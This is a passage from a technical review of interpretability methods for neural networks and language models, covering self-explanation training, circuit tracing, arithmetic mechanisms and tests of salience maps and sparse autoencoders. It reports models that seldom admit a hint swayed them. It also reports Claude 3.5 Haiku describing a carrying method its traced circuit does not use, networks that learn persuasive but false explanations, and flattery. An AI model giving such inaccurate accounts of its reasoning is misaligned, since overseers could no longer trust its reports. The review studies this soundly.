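| Effect of removing a hint | Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 58.1 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 8.9 |

Training made by far the largest difference. Without it, Qwen predicted for only 8.6% of questions that removing the hint would change its answer, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that the answer changed in about half of them. This matches the earlier finding that models seldom acknowledge hints. After training, a model explained itself 6 to 25 points better than another model explained it. The model explaining itself also needed less data. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama reached 71% of its final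 rating on descriptions, compared with 35% for Qwen.

Li and colleagues call this advantage "privileged access", a term that may overstate their finding. Two close relatives of Llama-3.1-8B described its features as well as the model itself did, with ratings of 77.0 and 77.1. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B was rated 63.9 at first, but reached 74.1 after the researchers trained a conversion between the two models' activations. The quality of the descriptions seems to depend on how similar the explaining model's activations are to those of the model under study. A copy is useful because it is the most similar model available, not because it can observe something hidden from every other model. On the hint questions, a copy might also succeed by working out what it would answer without the hint, which requires no knowledge of its internal steps.

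The results also depend on the methods that supplied the answers. Patching and removing a hint are direct experiments, so the recorded effects are reliable for the inputs tested. The feature descriptions are less certain because they share the weaknesses of sparse autoencoders and of the labels attached to their features. The model under study stays fixed while its copy changes, so strictly speaking, the copy describes its own earlier version. Natural language autoencoders also separate the model from the copy that writes about it. Li's group recommends using such reports for a quick first look and checking them with other methods when the stakes are high.

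The three questions also fall into different 2018 classes, even when the same kind of system answers them. A description of what activates a direction explains a representation, while the effect of removing a hint explains processing. In the alarm example, switching sensor 1 off has no effect on A or B, so a correct answer about the sensor is the same for both networks. Replacing the second hidden unit's value with its value when both sensors are off would make A output 2 but leave B's output at 1, so only this second type of question would require different answers from the two networks.

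Barez and colleagues now treat models that interpret themselves as one of six main directions for research on the internals of neural networks.

### Training for agreement between description and behaviour

*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general form of this training. Developers usually train a language model on one answer at a time, but some faults appear only when you compare several answers. For example, if a model agrees with each user's opinion, every reply may look reasonable until someone compares its replies to two users with opposite opinions.

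Pres and Li's group therefore add a consistency function, φ, that scores two or more answers together. In a simple version, φ is 0 if the answers are consistent and −1 if they are not, and training maximises

L(θ) + λ E[φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂)].

Here θ is the model's parameters, L(θ) is the ordinary training objective, x₁ and x₂ are related inputs, y₁ and y₂ are the model's answers to them, and λ sets the weight given to consistency. To reduce flattery, x₁ and x₂ could be the same question from users with different opinions. To improve self-description, x₁ could ask the model how it would respond to x₂. If the model says it would refuse a request and then complies, φ is −1.

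Training can remove an inconsistency between a network and its description by changing either one. Suppose network A comes with the description "switching sensor 1 off would silence the alarm". With sensor 2 still on, the alarm rings, so φ is −1. Training can correct the description to "the alarm would still ring", which Pres and colleagues call self-description. It can also change the network so that it ignores sensor 2, which they call self-alignment. This makes the original description true, but the alarm no longer responds to sensor 2. They keep L(θ) in the objective to prevent trivial solutions, and in this example it would penalise a network that stayed silent when only sensor 2 was on.

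Self-alignment can be the right choice when a model's description of itself is better than its behaviour. If a model says it gives everyone the same medical advice but adapts its advice to the user's opinions, its developers would rather change the advice than the description. But making the two consistent doesn't guarantee that either is good. Pres's group cite a 2026 experiment in which consistency training increased flattery in models that researchers had built for the purpose.

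The proposal is a research programme that has not yet been tested as a remedy, and its potential depends on what φ compares. If φ checks descriptions only against outputs, "the alarm rings if either sensor is on" gets a perfect score for both A and B without describing the steps of either. To reward a network for describing its own steps, φ would have to compare the description with the results of interventions on the network's hidden units, as in Li's patching task.

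## Circuit tracing, which explains processing through representations

To check a description of a network's steps, researchers need an independent way to find out what those steps were. They use circuit tracing to look for them inside the network. A circuit is the set of connected parts of a network's computation that produces a given behaviour. Tracing one means working out which internal values led to an output and how they affected each other. The basic experiment is activation patching, which researchers also use to check probes.

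### Activation patching

The researcher replaces one internal value with its value from a run on a different input, then runs the rest of the computation. At (1,1), network A's hidden units contribute +2 and −1, so A outputs 1. At (1,0), the second unit's value is 0. Patching that 0 into the run at (1,1) makes A output 2, so the second unit had been lowering the output by 1. Network B also outputs 1 at (1,1), but only its first unit contributes. Its second unit is 0 at both inputs, so the same patch doesn't change B's output.

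The table shows the output at (1,1) after patching one unit at a time.

| Input that supplies the new value | A, first unit | A, second unit | B, first unit | B, second unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (0,1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (0,0) | −1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Patching in values from (1,0) or (0,0) shows that networks A and B work differently, but values from (0,1) have the same effects on both. A researcher who tried only (0,1) could wrongly conclude that A and B take the same steps. Hu and colleagues point out that patching results in real networks also depend on which replacement is used and how the effect is measured.

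They also warn that showing a component matters doesn't establish what it does. The patch from (1,0) alone leaves open whether A's second unit detects that both sensors are on or only that the second one is. If it detected only the second sensor, it would have the same value at (0,1) as at (1,1), so the patch from (0,1) would leave the output at 1. The output changes to 2, so the unit must need both sensors.

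### Finding a circuit

A language model has too many internal values to patch one by one, so researchers usually start with large components. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron), a set of neurons that processes each token separately. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, searched for the components that Llama3-8B uses for arithmetic. For a prompt such as "226 − 68 =", they replaced the output of one head or block with its output on a random other prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and calculated

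E = ½ × [(P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r)].

Here r is the correct answer, 158, and r′ is the other prompt's answer, 38. P is a token's probability before the patch, and P\* is its probability after it. E is large if the patch makes 38 more likely or 158 less likely.

Nikankin's group then tested whether the components with large effects were enough by setting all the others to their average activation over the arithmetic prompts. This preserved 96% of the difference in the correct answer's score between the intact model and one with every component set to its average. The circuit contains most of the MLP blocks but very few attention heads. The heads copy information about the numbers and the operator to the last token, where MLP blocks in the second half of the network produce the answer.

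A circuit of this kind shows where the computation happens but does not explain it, since each block contains thousands of neurons. The features inside the blocks are difficult to trace. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that an interpretable feature is typically a combination of a very large number of neurons. Each neuron has its own nonlinearity, so the circuits can become intractably large.

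### Building a replacement model

A transcoder avoids this problem because its features predict an MLP block's output from its input and so can take the place of the neurons. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer version, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of the MLP block there and in every later layer. If x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the features' activations a(ℓ) and the predicted output ŷ(ℓ) are

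a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ)), ŷ(ℓ) = Σ D(k→ℓ) a(k), adding up over all layers k from the first to ℓ.

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training adjusts the matrices E and D to minimise the squared difference between ŷ(ℓ) and the block's real output, plus a penalty on active features.

Ameisen's group trained transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active per token. The largest for Haiku had 30 million, of which about 235 were active per token. Training takes considerable computing power. The group estimates that a transcoder with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B, an open model, would take about 3,800 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. Anthropic has released an open-source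 library for finding circuits, so researchers elsewhere can use the method.

The replacement model keeps the original model's attention layers but uses the transcoder's predictions in place of the MLP outputs. With the largest transcoder for the research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

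A model whose output differs from the original's half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They fix the attention patterns and scaling factors at their values from the original model's run, and add an error term to each predicted MLP output to make up the difference from the true output. The local model's output then matches the original's exactly. This match doesn't show that the transcoder is good, because the error terms would produce it even if the transcoder had learned nothing. A more informative measure is how much of the output depends on the error terms.

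A transcoder can reproduce a network's outputs without error and still misdescribe how the network computes them. Suppose a transcoder learns to imitate network A from the four on-off inputs. Network B's two units would do this perfectly and incur a smaller penalty than A's own units. At (1,1), B has one active unit, with a value of 1, whereas A has two, with values of 2 and 1. At the other inputs the penalties are equal. Training would therefore favour B's steps as the explanation of A, with no error terms to reveal the mistake. The difference would show only on an input outside the training set, such as one half on both sensors.

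Ameisen's group acknowledges this risk and hopes to reduce it by training on varied text and by making the transcoder match the output of every block, not just the final answer. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar requirement in its definition of a faithful explanation, which must be detailed enough to reconstruct what each component does. Matching every block limits how far the replacement's steps can diverge from the original's between blocks, but not within them.

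### Drawing and pruning the graph

Once the attention patterns are fixed, the only nonlinear steps left in the local replacement model are the features' own thresholds. The input to a feature t is then a simple sum over the earlier nodes s:

input to t = Σ aₛ wₛₜ,

where aₛ is the activation of s and wₛₜ is the strength of its connection to t. Each term in the sum is an arrow in the attribution graph. The graph's nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the likely output tokens. Nothing leads into an error node, because the method has no account of where the error came from.

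Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute strengths of the arrows and scale them so that those leading into each node add up to 1. If M is the matrix of these strengths, M² gives the influence along two-step paths, M³ along three-step paths, and so on. The total is

M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. Keeping only the nodes with the most influence on the output reduces their number about tenfold, at the cost of about 20% of the explained behaviour. The researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand. The simple diagrams they publish therefore involve a good deal of human judgement.

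### Checking the graph against the original model

The graph describes the replacement model, so its paths are hypotheses about the original model. Researchers test them by intervening on the original. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had a path from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and from there to "Austin". They then suppressed the Texas features in Haiku itself and activated features for California, found with a similar prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the answer depended on an intermediate step representing the state.

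Some successful interventions are weaker evidence than others, because the method nearly guarantees that changing one feature will have the predicted direct effect on the next. The informative results concern later steps and the final output. Over 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect of removing the first feature. Predictions were reasonably good a few layers after an intervention but much worse many layers later. They also often had to push features well outside their normal range to change the answer, which suggests that the graphs capture only part of each mechanism.

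### What the graphs leave unexplained

Lindsey's group estimates that the method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases are successes, and even these cover only a small fraction of what the model does.

The largest gap is that the graphs trace the information that attention heads move, but not why the heads move it. When Haiku picked 1945 from three possible dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that it answered "B" because features marked B as the correct option. The graph did not show how the model knew that 1945 was correct. In other cases, error terms hide the important part of the processing. When a request for malicious software was written in scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the researchers could not trace what led the model to refuse.

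The graphs also omit inactive features. A graph for network B at (1,1) would show a single path, from the first sensor through the first unit to the output. It would omit the second unit, whose value is 0 only because the first sensor cancels the second. Someone who saw only this graph might expect the output to drop to 0 if the first sensor were off, but the second unit would then activate and prevent the drop. Barez and colleagues list the fidelity of proxies among the field's open problems.

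### A method in two classes

Circuit tracing falls into two of Gilpin and colleagues' three classes, explaining both representations and processing. Its units are learned features, and saying what a feature stands for explains a representation. The graph explains processing because it traces a path from a prompt to an output. As with LIME, the explanation comes from a proxy, but this proxy, the transcoder, imitates the model's internal blocks and not only its outputs.

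If researchers mislabel a feature, their description of the path will be false even when every arrow is correct. The description will also be false if the proxy takes different steps from the original model, because it will then show a path that the original never followed, even if the labels are correct.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition is a good test case because researchers can record how each feature responds to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, instead of guessing its meaning from samples of text. From text alone, Ameisen's group had wrongly taken one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5", but it responded when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9.

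Given the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Haiku answers 95. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model computes the approximate size of the sum and its last digit in parallel. On one path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. On the other, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate the "6 + 9" feature, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two sum features promote 95, which is close to 92 and ends in 5.

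The "6 + 9" feature works like an entry in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues show why the model needs such intermediate steps. A feature is active when its input exceeds a threshold, and that input is the sum of one number that depends on the first operand and another that depends on the second. The inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 therefore add up to the same total as those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If a feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in a single step.

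Interventions mostly supported the graph. Suppressing the features for a last digit of 6 or 9 weakened the last-digit path and left the size path mostly intact. With the 6 suppressed, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. But with the 9 suppressed, it answered 91 rather than 92, the answer expected if it had added 6 and 6. The researchers caution against reading much into the exact numbers.

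A journal citation provided a better test of the "6 + 9" feature. The feature was also active when the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of *Polymer*. The answer, 1995, is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal began. When Lindsey's group replaced the feature with one for "9 + 9", the prediction changed to 1998. The feature evidently contributes to addition in general, not only in prompts that look like sums.

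### Heuristics in single neurons

Nikankin and colleagues had earlier found similar pieces in the neurons of other models. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer in the second half of the network were enough for accurate arithmetic. Many responded to a simple pattern, such as an even first number or a result between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of suitable answers. The correct answer gets a little support from many neurons, and no single neuron determines it. The researchers call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

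The researchers sorted the neurons by comparing the prompts that activated each one most with the prompts that a given pattern would select, and counted an overlap above 0.6 as a match. By this test, 91% of the important neurons matched at least one pattern. Disabling all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on prompts with that pattern by 29 percentage points on average, from 95%, and usually had less effect on other prompts. The neurons clearly matter for the prompts that their labels predict, but the labels are less certain. People drew up the list of patterns, and a neuron with a more complicated role could still overlap enough with a simple pattern to be given its label.

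### Numbers as positions on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began with the form that numbers take in the activations. They modelled the activation for a number a as a weighted combination of a itself and pairs of waves,

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Each pair of waves places the number on a circle, like a hand on a dial that makes one turn every T steps. The circles and the straight-line term a together form what the paper calls a generalised helix. Adding two numbers means adding their angles on each circle. The paper calls this the Clock algorithm, and it works as follows for 36 + 59.

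| Dial | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Total, less full turns | What it shows about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| T = 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | A multiple of 5 |
| T = 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Ends in 5 |
| T = 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

To test whether models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched activations calculated from their formula into GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. At the most effective layer, the patch raised the score of the correct sum by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activations and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. The helix evidently keeps most of the information GPT-J needs for addition. The helix did less well on some other tasks, such as dividing by 5, so it is probably not the whole representation.

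In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, carry the helices for the two numbers to the last token. MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and later blocks turn it into the answer. The paper suggests that the blocks build the sum's helix using identities like cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but it could not isolate that calculation in the model.

### The model's own account

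When Lindsey's group asked Haiku in a chat how it had reached 95, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The group traced the "95" in that chat and found the same features as with the shorter prompt.

The account is partly accurate, because Haiku does use the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5. But nothing in the traced paths corresponds to carrying a 1. The interventions are also evidence against carrying, because suppressing the last digits hardly changed the size path, whereas in the school method the tens digit depends on the carry. The graph is incomplete, so a carrying step could still exist in the unexplained part. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training, in which the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. Chain-of-thought tests could not have detected the mismatch, because Haiku wrote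 its account after the answer.

### Which findings conflict

| Source | Models | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Which features led to 95? | Separate paths for approximate size and last digit |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama3-8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | What do the important neurons respond to? | Many simple numerical patterns |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3.1-8B | What form do numbers take, and how does the model combine them? | Helices, combined by adding angles |
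| Haiku's own account | Claude 3.5 Haiku | How did it get 95? | Adding the ones, carrying the 1, adding the tens |

Haiku's account of how it reached its answer conflicts with the circuit traced for that same answer. Interventions support the circuit, while the account is only plausible.

Most of the other findings are compatible. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 could be reading the dial with T = 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that formulas combining the same waves described GPT-J's most important neurons quite well. When they replaced the neurons' inputs with values from these formulas, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real values. Ameisen's group also regards Haiku's features as roughly high- and low-precision versions of the Clock method, though some features, such as one for numbers starting with 95, do not fit its waves.

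The two papers disagree about whether a single procedure produces the sum. Nikankin's group conclude that models use an unordered collection of rules and no robust algorithm, while Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that they use the Clock. Both papers studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so a difference in models can't explain the disagreement. The main evidence for the Clock is that a helix for the sum appears in the activations and affects the answer. But a model that represents numbers as helices would probably represent the sum as one too, even if it had found the sum by combining heuristics. The evidence for the helix is therefore much better than the evidence that the model computes the sum by adding angles. Identifying the missing step in GPT-J's MLP blocks would decide the question.

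Haiku's circuit suggests a middle position, in which heuristics feed into one another in a definite order. Ameisen and colleagues call this a "graph of heuristics", but they have shown it only in their own two models.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

More than one circuit can pass the same test. Suppose a network contains the hidden units of both A and B, and its output is half of A's plus half of B's. An alarm rings whenever the output is above 0.25. Either half alone gives 0.5 when a sensor is on and 0 otherwise. One researcher could delete B's units and report that the network counts sensors, and another could delete A's units and report that it copies the first sensor. Both circuits would reproduce the alarm's behaviour perfectly, although the intact network uses both.

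For example, Méloux and colleagues found 85 parts of a trained XOR network that were each sufficient on their own. Nobody can search a language model as exhaustively as they searched that network. The 96% score for Llama3-8B's arithmetic circuit shows that the circuit's components are nearly sufficient, but another set of components might also work.

Gao's group also removed circuits from their weight-sparse transformers to test whether the circuits were necessary. In the combined network, that test would reveal another route, because the alarm would still work without A's units. But a network can use a circuit that fails this test. Lindsey's group found parallel routes in almost every prompt they studied, including a direct connection from Dallas to Austin alongside the path through Texas. Ameisen and colleagues therefore consider necessity too strict a requirement when several mechanisms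 work together.

Separately trained networks can differ as well. Kantamneni and Tegmark mention small transformers trained on addition that wraps around at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. Some use the Clock method and others the Pizza algorithm. But Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the general algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model size, even though different components carried it out. A description of Haiku's addition as "find the size and the last digit separately" might likewise still hold with a new transcoder, even if few of the individual features reappeared.

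## How each kind of explanation is tested and which results can be compared

A salience map, a probe result and a written explanation support different claims about a network, so a test that suits one may be useless for another. Gilpin and colleagues noted in 2018 that the three classes of explanation did not share evaluation criteria, and found four kinds of test in the literature.

- **Completeness compared to the original model.** Researchers measure how closely the explanation reproduces the network's own outputs.
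- **Completeness on a substitute task.** The explanation does not predict the output, so researchers compare it with something else that they can measure, such as how much the output changes when they cover part of an image.
- **Detecting a known bias.** Researchers take networks that they know to have a particular bias, and others that lack it, and check whether the explanation reveals the difference.
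- **Human evaluation.** People judge whether the explanation is reasonable, or use it to predict what the network will do.

The survey matches these tests to the classes as follows.

| Processing | Representation | Explanation-producing |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness to the model | Completeness on a substitute task | Human evaluation |
| Completeness on a substitute task | Detecting biases | Detecting biases |

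The table uses "substitute task" for different kinds of test. For a salience map, the task is to match the network's measured sensitivity to its input, while for a layer or a neuron it is usually a labelling task, such as recognising bird species or outlining airplanes. A map's score on its task therefore cannot be meaningfully compared with a neuron's score on a labelling task.

### A proxy's error

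Proxy models are the easiest explanations to test because researchers can compare a proxy's outputs with the network's. They can also measure the proxy's complexity, for instance by counting the inputs it uses. Networks A and B both output 0, 1, 1 and 1 for the four combinations of their sensor values. The table shows the best proxy at each level of complexity, with all four combinations weighted equally. The last column counts the combinations on which the proxy matches the network when proxy outputs above 0.5 are treated as 1 and all others as 0.

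| Proxy | Terms besides the constant | Mean squared error | Correct on-off answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.1875 | 3 of 4 |
| 0.5 + 0.5·x1 | 1 | 0.125 | 3 of 4 |
| 0.25 + 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 | 2 | 0.0625 | 4 of 4 |
| x1 + x2 − x1·x2 | 3 | 0 | 4 of 4 |

This is the curve from maximum interpretability to maximum completeness that Gilpin's group wanted researchers to report. The choice of error measure also matters, because the last proxy has a lower squared error than the one above it, but their on-off answers are equally accurate.

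An error of zero holds only for the inputs tested. When both sensors are at 0.5, the last proxy gives 0.75, while A gives 1 and B gives 0.5. For large networks, Gilpin and colleagues recommend measuring the error only near the input that the proxy is meant to explain. Two proxies' errors are therefore comparable if the proxies imitate the same network on the same inputs and their errors are measured in the same way. Even then, a low error supports only a claim about outputs. Errors on the table's inputs can't distinguish A from B, because every row is the same for both.

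### Salience maps and measured effects

A salience map doesn't predict an output, so researchers have to decide what its scores should match. Gilpin's group suggest checking how closely the map agrees with the results of occlusion. They cite *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017), but that paper uses a broader test, which removes many features at once and includes occlusion among the methods being tested.

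Their standard is a property called Sensitivity-n. A method has it if, for every set S of n features,

Σ Rᵢ (over the features in S) = F(x) − F(x with the features in S set to zero),

where Rᵢ is the score of feature i. The scores of any n features must add up to the change in output when someone removes those n together. Occlusion of single features has this property for n = 1 by construction. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero has it when n is the total number of features, because its scores sum to the output difference.

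Network A at (1,1) shows that one set of scores cannot always do both.

| Sensors removed | Actual drop in output | Drop implied by occlusion scores (0, 0) | Drop implied by integrated gradients (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The scores could be right in both rows only if each sensor's score were 0 and the two scores added up to 1. Ancona and colleagues proved that the methods they studied have the property for every n only when the model behaves linearly. If a researcher treats single occlusions as the truth, integrated gradients fails on A, although its scores correctly describe what happens when both sensors are turned off. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains that occlusion measures the effect of removing one feature from the full input and ignores all other combinations.

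Ancona's group therefore measured how close each method comes to satisfying the property. For each set size, from one feature to about 80% of the input, they drew 100 random sets of features and calculated the correlation between the sum of a set's scores and the change in output after removing it. They averaged the results over about a thousand inputs. Occlusion was best at finding the few most important features, but its correlation fell steadily as the sets grew. Integrated gradients was better at capturing the effects of many features together. On a very shallow network that classified film reviews, all the methods did almost equally well because the network was nearly linear.

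These results are comparable because every method was tested on the same networks and inputs, with the same removals. But setting random pixels to zero produces unnatural images, so the damage itself may have caused some of the measured changes.

The test also doesn't suit the plain gradient, which measures the effect of very small changes. Ancona's group illustrate the difference with a formula for the capital that two investments will produce, 1.05·x1 + 10·x2, where x1 is $100,000 and x2 is $1,000. The second investment is the better place for the next dollar, which would produce $10 there and only $1.05 in the first. The first investment still contributes more of the $115,000 total, $105,000 against $10,000, so the two opposite rankings are both correct because they answer different questions.

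### Networks with a known bias

The best-known test of the third kind comes from Kim and colleagues, who used it on their concept activation vectors. They wrote captions into pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, then trained four networks, each on a different version of this dataset. In one version, every caption named the right class. In the others, a fixed share of the captions were random words, such as "rabbit" on a picture of a cab, and that share differed between versions. Each network could learn to classify using the picture, the caption or both.

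To find out whether each network relied on the picture or the caption, they tested it on pictures without captions. Only a network that relied on the picture should remain accurate. They then made one concept vector for each class's pictures and another for its captions, and checked whether the TCAV scores agreed with the accuracy results.

The scores followed the accuracy closely. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture, even the one whose captions were always right, and the score for the picture concept was high in all of them. For cucumbers, some networks relied more on the caption. Accuracy without captions and the score for the picture concept both rose as the captions became less reliable.

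The ground truth is only approximate, as Kim's group acknowledge. Accuracy on uncaptioned pictures shows whether the network can classify from the picture alone, but it can't distinguish a network that uses only the picture from one that uses both the picture and the caption. Still, this is much better evidence than a concept vector that just looks sensible, because the researchers had an independent reason to expect a particular answer.

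They also tested salience maps on these networks, a rare use of the same test on methods from two classes. Fifty crowd workers saw pictures with their maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. The workers were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

This comparison somewhat favoured TCAV, because the researchers gave it the two concepts and read off a number, whereas the workers had to judge from coloured pixels. The 52% therefore reflects both the maps and how well the workers read them, which makes it the relevant figure for someone who intends to show salience maps to users.

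### Why human ratings reward persuasion

Herman warned that relying on human ratings can lead researchers to build persuasive systems instead of transparent ones. Ancona and colleagues describe a similar problem with salience maps, which people judge more favourably when the maps match their expectations. In their example of a network recognising a handwritten zero, integrated gradients marked the empty space in the middle of the digit as important, but occlusion did not. A person might well prefer the map from integrated gradients, because an empty middle seems like a good reason to call something a zero. When they removed the highest-scoring pixels one at a time, the pixels chosen by occlusion lowered the output faster at first, but after about 20 removals those chosen by integrated gradients lowered it faster. Which map was better therefore depended on how many pixels were removed, and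 looking at the maps could not have shown this.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) gives a more extreme example, an edge detector, which is a simple image filter that marks outlines. The filter has no access to the network, but its output looks strikingly similar to some salience maps. Anyone who rated maps by how well they picked out the bird in a photograph could give the edge detector a good score.

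Human judges provide a better test of an explanation when they have to use it. The 2018 survey suggests asking them to predict the network's behaviour or find its biases, since their answers can be right or wrong.

In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three large machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 56% claimed to test faithfulness, and 11% included a user study. The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. The most common way to evaluate an explanation was to compare it with expert knowledge, which 44.1% reported doing. This favours explanations that agree with the expert, even when the network works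 differently. Another 23.5% had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. The sample is small, but it suggests that many people who use these methods have no good way to check them.

### Bad reasoning or bad reporting

Human ratings are especially hard to interpret when a network explains itself because, as Gilpin and colleagues point out, they evaluate the network and its explanation together. If a network identifies a gull and explains its answer in a sentence, the answer may be right or wrong, and the explanation may be good or bad in either case.

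| | The network used the bird | The network used the background |
|---|---|---|
| "Because of its white head" | True | False, but sounds reasonable |
| "Because it is over water" | False, and makes a sound network look bad | True, and reveals a fault |

Judges who rate how reasonable the sentences are will like both sentences about the head and dislike both about the water, so they will reward the false explanation that hides a fault and penalise the true one that reveals it. If a developer trains the network on these ratings, the network will learn to mention the head.

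Researchers have to change the input and check the network's answer to tell bad reasoning from bad reporting. If they replace the water with a forest and the network no longer answers "gull", the background mattered, and the sentence about the water accurately reported bad reasoning. If the answer stays the same, the sentence probably misreported the reasoning. Hint tests for chains of thought work on the same principle, because the researchers know which influence they planted.

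### Running a method on a randomised network

In another test, which works for methods in any class, researchers run the method on a network with random weights. This network has learned nothing, so if its explanation looks the same as the trained network's, the explanation cannot be about what the trained network learned.

Adebayo and colleagues introduced this test for salience maps. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Its accuracy on new images was no better than guessing, so a map from this network could not reflect any real connection between images and labels.

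| Method | Result when the weights are random |
|---|---|
| Gradient | The map changes substantially |
| GradCAM, which uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer | The map changes substantially |
| Integrated gradients | The object stays visible, but the signs of the scores become unrelated to the originals |
| Guided backpropagation, which drops negative gradients on the way back through the network | The map hardly changes |
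| Guided GradCAM, which combines the two | The map hardly changes |

Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so the photograph's shapes appear in the map whatever the network does. A user who looks only at the shapes would not notice that the network was broken, but one who checked the numbers would.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the result of the original test depends on the images. It used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for each trained network and gave a visibly different map for a random one, so it passed, as did the plain gradient. The choice of images probably matters because a picture of a single object leaves little else for a map to highlight. This is a good objection to ranking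 methods by the original test, but it doesn't justify trusting a map because it outlines the object, a practice the original test was meant to discourage.

Passing is also a low standard, because the test detects methods that ignore the network but not methods that ignore its steps. Replacing A's weights with random ones would normally change its outputs, and so change the explanation given by any method that responds to outputs. But replacing A with B leaves the outputs at the four inputs unchanged, so a proxy fitted to those inputs would be the same for both networks.

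### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised copies of those models. For each autoencoder, a separate language model wrote descriptions of 100 features, then used each description to judge whether marked words in a passage were the ones that activated the feature.

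In many settings, the descriptions worked about as well for the random models as for the trained ones, and in the largest model the results overlapped. In the smallest models, the random models scored lower. The researchers also fed a trained model a new random vector for each occurrence of a word, so that even repeated words had nothing in common. Scores then fell nearly to chance. The random models evidently did well because they preserved information about which words were in the text.

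Features from random models tended to respond to a single word or a handful of words at every layer, while features in later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. A feature that responds to one word is very easy to describe, so a high score shows only that the description fits. Heap and colleagues say their result does not mean autoencoders miss what a trained model has learned.

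Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised part of the autoencoder and left the language model intact. In some versions, the feature directions were either fixed at random or allowed to move only a limited distance from a random start. In another, the encoder's weights, which decide what activates each feature, were random.

| Measure | Fully trained autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
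|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing specific facts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

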